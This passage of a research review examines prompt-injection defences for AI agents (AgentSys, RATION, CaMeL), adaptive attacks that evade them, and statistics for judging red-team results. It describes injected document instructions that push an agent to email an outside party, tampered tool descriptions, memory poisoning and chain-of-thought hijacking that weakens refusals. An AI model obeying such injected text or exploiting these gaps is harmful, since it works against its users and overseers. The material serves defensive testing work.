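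More recent designs still differ in what they try to stop. *PRA-RAG* (2026) guarantees a limit on how far poisoned passages can shift an answer's meaning, but it focuses on false content rather than prompt injection. Wei, Hu and colleagues (2026) argue in *ShieldRAG* that existing defences remain vulnerable when an attacker combines several kinds of poisoning.

### AgentSys: isolated readers with short replies

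CaMeL's planning model can't react to what the tools return, so it fails many tasks. *AGENTSYS* (Wen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) lets the main agent react, but only to a condensed version of each result. Before calling a tool, the main agent specifies the information it needs, such as a name and an email address. A temporary worker agent reads the tool's raw output and returns an object with those fields. The raw output never enters the main agent's context.

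A worker may call more tools to find the information. If one of those calls could change something, for example by sending a message, another model first checks it against the user's request. The checking model doesn't see the raw output, so hostile text can't influence it directly. If it rejects the call, the system strips the output of anything that looks like an instruction, and the worker tries again.

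On AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini, AgentSys cut the attack success rate from 30.66 to 0.78 per cent. Its isolation, without the check or the removal of instructions, cut the rate to 2.19 per cent. With AgentSys, the agent completed 64 per cent of ordinary tasks, about the same as without a defence. CaMeL stopped every attack but completed 30 per cent of ordinary tasks.

Wen and colleagues acknowledge that a text field can still carry hostile words to the main agent. The code checks only that the worker's reply is a valid data object, so a worker could add fields that the main agent never requested. An attack the researchers wrote to exploit this succeeded in 1.43 per cent of cases. An automated attacker that revised its text after each failure succeeded in 2.06 per cent of cases overall and 6.94 per cent in the banking tasks. Both attacks targeted the same small model, so the results may not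 apply to newer ones.

### RATION: limits based on earlier runs

Du and colleagues let the agent read outside text and plan freely, but limit what it can do. Before a task starts, a model turns the user's request into rules, such as a permitted recipient or a maximum payment. RATION adds a list of tools that similar tasks have used, along with limits on the number of actions and the amount of text processed. These limits are typically set so that 95 per cent of earlier runs would have stayed within them. Ordinary software then checks every tool call.

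In one example, the user asks the agent to process a request for a price quote and send an acknowledgement to a particular address. The document contains an instruction to also email an outside auditor. RATION blocks that email because its address isn't the permitted one.

The limits based on earlier runs are less strict. When the agent reaches one, RATION prompts it to reconsider and raises the limit by half. A limit of 10 actions becomes 15, then 22.5, then about 34, so a hijacked agent that persists can eventually reach many times the original limit.

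RATION lowered the attack success rate on DTap from 38.7 to 16.5 per cent, and to 1.4 per cent or less on the other three benchmarks. The agent completed nearly as many ordinary tasks as it did without a defence. The largest loss was 5 percentage points, on AgentDyn.

Du and colleagues then gave two automated attackers a description of RATION and feedback from each run. In DTap's telecom tasks, these adaptive attackers succeeded 12.0 and 15.7 per cent of the time, compared with 6.4 per cent for fixed attacks. They succeeded mostly by changing tool descriptions, which RATION assumes are trustworthy. When the researchers restored the original descriptions before each run and repeated the attacks, both rates fell to 1.2 per cent.

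The other defences faced only the texts written against RATION. Those texts still succeeded against CaMeL in 47 and 38 per cent of cases. An attacker who adapted to CaMeL might do better, so the results don't show how the two defences would compare if each faced its own adaptive attacker.

### Assumptions, rules and code

The table separates what follows from each design from what the researchers could only measure.

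| Design | Follows from the design | Depends on | Known only from tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | Outside text can't add a tool call to the plan | Trustworthy requests and tool descriptions | Tasks completed, harm from false data |
| RobustRAG | Certain test questions get a correct answer | At most k′ hostile passages | Accuracy on all other questions |
| AgentSys | The main agent never reads raw tool output | Workers that are properly isolated | How often hostile text gets through in a reply |
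| RATION | The agent can't make calls that break a fixed rule | A model that writes the right rules | Attack success rates |

A red team can test CaMeL by looking for ways to make its assumptions false, such as changing a tool description or passing text through a second agent. It doesn't need to try thousands of wordings to find out whether hostile notes can add a step to CaMeL's plan.

The rules themselves need testing because a system can enforce a bad rule perfectly. If a user asks RATION's agent to reply to "the supplier" without giving an address, the request may not contain enough information to rule out the attacker's address. Choi and colleagues had to extend CaMeL's rules to cover the final answer shown to the user, and they warn that writing a complete set of rules is much harder for a real agent than for a benchmark. A red team should also record how many ordinary tasks the rules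 block, since developers may loosen rules that block too many.

The code may also fail to do what the proof assumes. Besides the labelling bug that Choi and colleagues found, Garby and colleagues identified cases where CaMeL's interpreter loses track of untrusted data. Suppose a program sets a variable to "no" and changes it to "yes" only if an email contains a certain word. If the word is missing, the variable may keep its trusted label even though the email determined its value. Garby and colleagues also found that CaMeL can leak information when it retries a failed program, because an observer can learn something from which attempts the rules block. Multi-CaMeL doesn't retry failed programs, but it extends the same interpreter and can lose track of untrusted data in the same way.

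## What the cases share and how much a failed attack tells

An attacker can't add a step to CaMeL's plan by rewording hostile notes, as long as the design's assumptions hold. Most of the attacks in the other cases failed for reasons that a better-informed attacker could get around. The table compares the nine cases.

| Case | Who controls the text or image | What it changes | What blocked the first attack | Did the attacker adapt? | Result |
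|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed objects | Whoever makes the object | What the classifier sees | Changes of distance and angle | Yes | Classifier called the turtle a rifle in 82% of photographs |
| Image defences | Whoever supplies the image | What the classifier sees and, in a few defences, which stored images it consults | Missing or misleading gradients | Yes | Attacks broke six of seven defences completely in 2018 |
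| Pages for Bing Copilot and Perplexity | A seller | Which product the model recommends | Nothing, since the questions sent the assistant to the pages | No | Attacks worked, but mostly without competing in an ordinary search |
| Seven recommendation attacks | A seller | Search rank, reranking and the answer | Retrieval or reranking, depending on the attack | No | Some did worse in the full pipeline and one did better |
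| Poisoned documents | Someone who can add documents | Which chunks the system retrieves, and the answer | Chunking and reranking | Yes | Success rose from 13 to 92% of questions |
| Agent memory | Another user, or an outsider whose text the agent reads | What the agent stores and later recalls | Existing memories, and rewriting before storage | Yes | Attack altered 91–95% of answers on one system, if the query contained a trigger |
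| Twelve language-model defences | A user or an outsider | The model's response and its next tool calls | Prompts, training, filters or secret checks | Yes | Over 90% success against most of the defences |
| OpenAI's trained attackers | Usually an outsider | One tool result, and what the agent does next | The target model's training | Yes, by learning | GPT-5.6, trained on such attacks, resisted over 96% of new ones in one test |
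| CaMeL and RobustRAG | An outsider | Data inside a fixed plan, or one vote per passage | The system's design | In part | False data still succeeded in 23% of cases against CaMeL with its standard rules |

The figures in the last column can't rank the cases, because they count different things, such as photographs, questions and test scenarios. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) argues more generally that differences in attack success rates often don't justify calling one system safer than another.

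In five of the cases (printed objects, image defences, poisoned documents, agent memory and language-model defences), researchers adapted the attack to the obstacle and then usually succeeded. Some obstacles, such as chunking and a camera's distance from a sign, weren't there for security, and they may do little against an attacker who has planned for them.

The table probably overstates how often redesigned attacks work, because researchers are more likely to publish a successful attack than a failed one. GPT-5.6 and CaMeL's strict mode held up better, though the strict mode completed far fewer tasks.

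### Random, discrete and stateful pipelines

Repeating a run gives a better estimate of how often an attack works when the pipeline is random, but it doesn't help with a fixed cutoff, because a page with a similarity of 0.71 will miss a cutoff of 0.74 every time.

Random variation in the questions can make a cutoff easier for an attacker to overcome. Suppose travellers word their questions differently, so that the hotel page's similarity is normally distributed with a mean of 0.71 and a standard deviation of 0.03. The system then retrieves the page for about 16 per cent of questions, and an edit that raises the mean to 0.73 increases this to 37 per cent. With one fixed question, the same edit might make no visible difference. A tester who varies the questions therefore gets a more realistic success rate and can see whether an edit is helping.

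In a stateful pipeline, each independent trial needs its own copy of the account. Following 300 accounts for 20 sessions each therefore takes 6,000 sessions but provides only 300 independent attempts to plant a record.

### What 300 failures rule out

If an attack succeeds with probability p on each run, the chance of seeing no successes in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5 per cent:

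p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

After 300 failed attacks, the upper bound on the success rate is about 1 per cent. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that ruling out a rate of 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 failures, and ruling out 0.01 per cent takes about 30,000. Even at 0.01 per cent, a system that answers a million questions a day would give 100 bad answers a day.

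Kaur doesn't conclude that such tests are useless. A clean result is informative about common failures, though it provides almost no information about rare ones. Getting no harmful answers from 520 prompts is about 14 times as likely if the true rate of harm is 0.5 per cent as if it is 1 per cent, so it is good evidence for the lower rate. But the same result is only 1.3 times as likely at a rate of 0.05 per cent as at 0.1 per cent.

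These calculations assume independent trials. Suppose a tester makes 300 prompts by writing ten versions of each of 30 templates, and the results within a template have a correlation of 0.1. A standard approximation divides the number of prompts by 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.1, or 1.9. The 300 prompts count as about 158 independent ones, and the upper bound rises to roughly 1.9 per cent. Kaur also warns against counting each attempt by an adaptive attacker as a trial. If an expert tries 100 texts and bases each one on the result of the last, the whole campaign counts as a single trial.

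More trials of one attack also can't extend the bound to a different attack. *Climbing the Hill* (Yin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra on 560 cases, with ten tries at each. Attackers trained with two existing methods succeeded in none of them. If the cases were independent, the upper bound on their success rate would be about 0.5 per cent of cases.

The training methods had failed because they learn from successful attacks, and they never produced one against this model. The researchers therefore trained an attacker in stages, first against the weaker GPT-5 nano, then against GPT-5.6 Luna and finally against Terra. They kept the attacking model, the training data and one of the two learning methods the same. The new attacker succeeded in 45 per cent of cases. An attacker trained without the middle stage succeeded in only 1.6 per cent. The bound of 0.5 per cent was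 a reasonable estimate for the original attackers, but it did not apply to a better-trained one.

### How far a failure lowers the chance of a flaw

To draw a conclusion about the system, a tester also needs to know how good the attack is at finding flaws. The tester first has to define a flaw, for instance as any permitted text that makes the assistant recommend the attacker's hotel in at least 5 per cent of runs. Let f be the probability, before the test, that the system has such a flaw. Let d be the attack's detection rate, the chance that it succeeds if a flaw exists. If the attack never appears to succeed on a system without a flaw, Bayes' rule gives

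P(flaw after a failed attack) = f(1 − d) / (1 − fd)

Suppose the probability of a flaw before the attack, f, is 50 per cent. If an attack with a detection rate of 20 per cent fails, the probability falls only to 44 per cent. If the detection rate is 95 per cent, it falls to 5 per cent.

The starting probability matters too. Someone who has read about the twelve broken language-model defences might think a similar new defence has a 90 per cent chance of having a flaw. After an attack with a 95 per cent detection rate fails, that chance is still 31 per cent.

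Several weak attacks can together make a strong test, but only if they target different flaws. If five attacks each have a detection rate of 20 per cent and their chances of success are independent, five failures lower the probability of a flaw from 50 to 25 per cent. If all five can find only the same fifth of possible flaws, the probability falls only to 44 per cent, the same as after one failure.

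Attacks can also seem to succeed when nothing important is wrong, for example because a grader counts harmless replies as successes. To judge how much evidence a failed attack provides, Kaur therefore compares how often the test reports success on unsafe systems and on acceptable ones. If the rates are 90 and 10 per cent, a failed attack is nine times as likely on an acceptable system as on an unsafe one. If they are 90 and 85 per cent, it is only 1.5 times as likely.

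### Estimating the detection rate with planted flaws

One way to estimate a detection rate is to plant flaws in a copy of the system and count how many the attack finds. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) did this for image classifiers in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*. For each photograph, they made many altered versions, some well within the permitted amount of change and others at the limit. They kept most of the classifier but trained a new final layer to separate the two groups. Since the versions at the limit got a different label from the original, each was a successful attack on the modified classifier. An attack that found no such image was too weak to show that the real classifier was secure.

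The researchers applied this test to the attacks that designers had used to evaluate thirteen published defences. Eleven of the attacks found the planted flaws less than 95 per cent of the time, and one of these found them for only 4 per cent of photographs. If a defence is thought to have a 50 per cent chance of being flawed, the failure of an attack that weak lowers the chance only to 49 per cent. The low score led the researchers to a bug in the designers' code. After they fixed it and ran the attack for longer, the attack found every planted flaw, and the real defence's accuracy under attack fell from 60 per cent to 1 per cent or less.

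A red team could do something similar with the travel assistant by making a copy with a planted flaw, such as a reranker that overrates pages written as questions and answers, or a memory that saves anything a page describes as a preference. A separate team would then run the planned attack without knowing what the flaw was. Repeating this with flaws at several stages would show whether the attack could expose flaws throughout the pipeline or only in the model that writes the answer.

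An easier test is to run the attack on a copy of the system with its defences switched off. If the attack fails there too, as AgentDojo's fixed message did on GPT-5 Mini, its failure against the defended system is only weak evidence that the defence works. But success against the undefended copy doesn't show that the attack can get past the defence.

Zimmermann and colleagues faced this problem with defences that detect altered images. They added a reversed test, in which the attack had to find an altered image that the detector would catch. An attack that ignores the detector is likely to fail at least one of the two tests. One published attack scored 26 per cent on the ordinary test and 63 per cent on the reversed one. A new attack that took the detector into account scored 99 per cent and cut the defence's accuracy from 99 to below 12 per cent.

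The real detection rate is uncertain even when the score is good, because natural flaws may be harder or easier to find than planted ones. Two of the thirteen evaluations passed the test despite serious problems. In one, the designers had given a sound attack the wrong label to work against, which testing with planted flaws couldn't reveal. In the other, the planted flaws were so easy to find that random guessing caught more than three quarters of them. Four improved attacks scored too low to pass but still broke the real defences.

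Small samples add to the uncertainty. If an attack finds 19 of 20 planted flaws, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its detection rate runs from about 75 to almost 100 per cent. If the chance of a flaw was 50 per cent before the attack, a failed attack would lower it to about 5 per cent at the best estimate of the detection rate, 95 per cent, but only to 20 per cent at a rate of 75 per cent. The estimate could be even less reliable if the model recognises the test and behaves differently.

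A stronger attack can also be used to measure a weaker one's detection rate on natural rather than artificial flaws, but only on those the stronger attack can find. Yin, Jin and colleagues found working attacks in 252 of their 560 cases, and the older training methods had found none of these.

### The case for testing realistic attackers

The calculations so far concern whether a flaw exists. A developer may care more about how much harm real attackers will do, and real attackers have limited skill, time and access. Apruzzese and colleagues point out that every system fails against someone with enough resources, so the purpose of security is to make attacks take more resources than they are worth. They found no evidence of adversarial examples in their case study of a commercial phishing-page detector. They also describe systems whose ordinary users can't tell whether a model has judged them,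 or find out only after a long delay. An attacker would struggle to improve an attack with so little feedback.

*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes a similar argument about software that detects network intruders. Outsiders can't see such a system's gradients and usually can't send it test queries, so simple changes made without any feedback are a more practical attack.

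*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) shows how failed attacks could inform an estimate of risk. In its example, experts write a representative set of requests from people who want an AI assistant's help to cause large-scale harm. The developer pays testers to try these requests and records how many each tester gets the assistant to fulfil in a given time. It then compares this effort with the time real attackers are likely to spend. A long series of failures before each success counts as evidence of safety, because many people would give up first.

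As an invented example, suppose 300 hotel owners would spend one day trying to manipulate a travel assistant, but only 20 would spend ten days. A defence that raises the work needed from one day to ten cuts the number of likely attackers from 300 to 20. A red team therefore learns something useful when a one-day attack fails, even if it knows that a month's work would succeed.

The argument depends on the testers being at least as capable as the attackers they represent. Clymer and colleagues require testers to be more skilled on average than the novices they stand in for, with comparable resources and a good reason to try hard. The developer also has to keep testing after release and respond before the estimated risk passes an agreed limit. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends giving testers extra advantages, because a real attacker might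 try much harder. It also acknowledges that developers need more research to connect the difficulty of an attack to the overall risk.

This approach is persuasive when each attacker has to do the work separately, but less so when one person can find a working text and sell it to the others. In the hotel example, the ten-day barrier would then apply only to the seller, and all 300 owners could attack by buying the text.

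A realistic attacker's abilities can also change quickly. The attacker in *Climbing the Hill* began as a small public model with 4 billion parameters, which succeeded in none of the cases against GPT-6 Luna. After training only against other models, it succeeded in 47.3 per cent. The training required many queries to commercial models, but someone who obtained the finished attacker wouldn't have to repeat it. An estimate based on realistic attackers therefore needs a date and regular revision.

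### Longer reasoning as a defence

In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (January 2025), Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI used failed attacks to support a positive claim about security. They tested whether the reasoning models o1-preview and o1-mini became harder to attack when the models spent more computing power reasoning before they answered. The researchers hadn't trained the models against the attacks in the study.

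In one set of tests, the model had to solve a mathematics problem while ignoring a marked block of text, which the attacker used to try to make it answer wrongly. The attacker filled the block with many examples of wrong answers, used another model to revise the text over up to 25 attempts, or directly optimised the model's internal representation of the text. In many of these tests, the success rate of an attack of fixed strength fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. The success rate also reached zero in most settings when the researchers planted instructions in web pages.

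These results were stronger evidence than failures alone, because the same attacks often worked when the models reasoned only briefly. The low-reasoning setting in effect served as the undefended copy, so the researchers knew the attacks could succeed.

The human tests gave a more modest result. Forty people attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning, without knowing which level they faced, until they had 20 successful prompts for each. They succeeded at every level, but needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest and about twice as many, 22.6, at the highest. The averages for the three middle levels ranged from 15.6 to 16.8, with no steady rise. These tests used OpenAI's content policies, which leave more room for interpretation than arithmetic does.

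Zaremba and colleagues reported other exceptions. Extra reasoning gave little protection when an attacker could reword a harmful request so that the rules no longer clearly forbade an answer. Some attacks worked by getting the model to reason less. A model was also often easier to attack when it reasoned for unusually long on a particular problem, apparently because its reasoning had become stuck and unproductive. The researchers said that more effective attacks might exist and that they weren't claiming the models were unbreakable.

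Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found the same benefit in smaller public models. Raising the reasoning limit from 100 to 16,000 tokens increased the share of injected instructions that one model ignored from about 35 to 75 per cent. But the result reversed when they checked the reasoning as well as the final answer. With another model, the share of cases in which the reasoning stayed free of the attacker's content fell from about 90 to below 20 per cent. This may be harmless if the reasoning stays private, but it matters if an attacker can read the reasoning or the model calls tools while reasoning.

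Longer reasoning helped much less against altered images. In OpenAI's test, the attack success rate fell only from 46 to 39 per cent. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) found that extra reasoning helped a model significantly if developers had first trained its image-processing part to resist such changes, and helped little otherwise. McDonald and colleagues suggest that, however long a model reasons, it has to understand an altered input well enough to apply its instructions.

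Other attackers targeted the reasoning itself. *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (2025) describes an attack that draws a model into very long, harmless reasoning, which weakens its tendency to refuse a harmful request. The attack succeeded in 94 to 100 per cent of cases on four models from 2025. In *Strong but Brittle* (2025), two attacks succeeded more than 85 per cent of the time at low, medium and high reasoning settings.

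*Replicating TEMPEST at Scale* (2025) suggests that the results conflict because studies that found reasoning harmful often used attacks designed to exploit it, while those that found it helpful used general attacks. The January 2025 study therefore supports only the claim that longer reasoning made several kinds of attack harder when the rules were clear and the reasoning was private. It doesn't show that longer reasoning protects a model from attacks designed to defeat that defence.

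### A test procedure for the travel assistant

Suppose a red team is testing the travel assistant before its release. It first maps every place where someone else's text can enter, such as web pages, reviews, emails and tool descriptions. For each place, the team lists the later steps the text could affect, including search queries, ranking, tool calls and saved memories. It also notes which steps vary at random, which have a cutoff and which depend on stored state.

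The team then logs every stage. For a hotel page, the logs record its similarity to each query, its rank before and after reranking, whether it reached the context, and what the assistant did and saved afterwards. Across 41,824 attack runs on 19 models, *INFUSE* (2026) found that agents rarely refused injected instructions explicitly, so the final answer alone may not show why an attack failed.

Next, the team runs each attack both in a forced context and end to end. If it works only in the forced context, an earlier stage is stopping it, and the team can find out which one from the logs. If it works only end to end, the attack text probably raises its own rank in the search results, as CORE-reason did. If it fails in both, the team tries it on a copy of the system without defences to see whether the attack is too weak.

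The team now optimises the text for the whole pipeline. It scores each draft on many sampled questions, gives partial credit for moving closer to a cutoff, and runs the search again after each substantial edit. Forced-context runs use fewer resources and can help sort the drafts, but the team should also keep some drafts that rank well in search but are less persuasive to the model. It saves a separate set of questions for the final measurement, so that the reported rate doesn't depend on questions used to optimise the text.

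The team raises the budget in steps, perhaps from 50 attempts per scenario to 100, 200 and 400, until the success rate levels off. A plateau is useful evidence only if the attacker was able to learn. The two trained attackers in *Climbing the Hill* would have stayed at zero however long they ran. If an attacker is stuck at zero, the team can practise on an easier target first or switch to a different method.

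Human testers then look for attacks that the automated search missed. The testers should include people who didn't build the defences, since *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* warns that testers and developers who work together may share blind spots. Successful human attacks can serve as new starting points for the automated search, and the team then repeats the budget test.

The report should state what the attackers could see and change, how many attempts they had, what counted as one trial, and how many trials succeeded. It should also give a confidence interval and how often the attack found planted flaws. Developers often leave out even the basic counts. In a preliminary review of nine documents about leading models, Kaur found only one result that gave exact numbers for both harmful cases and the total, and none that gave enough information to judge whether the trials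 were independent.

A useful report on the travel assistant might state that an attacker with a copy of the search system and 400 attempts per scenario failed in all 300 independent scenarios, which gives an upper bound of 1 per cent on that attack's success rate. It might add that the same attacker found 16 of 20 planted flaws but missed all four in the memory system. The developer would then know that the result provides little assurance about attacks through memory.
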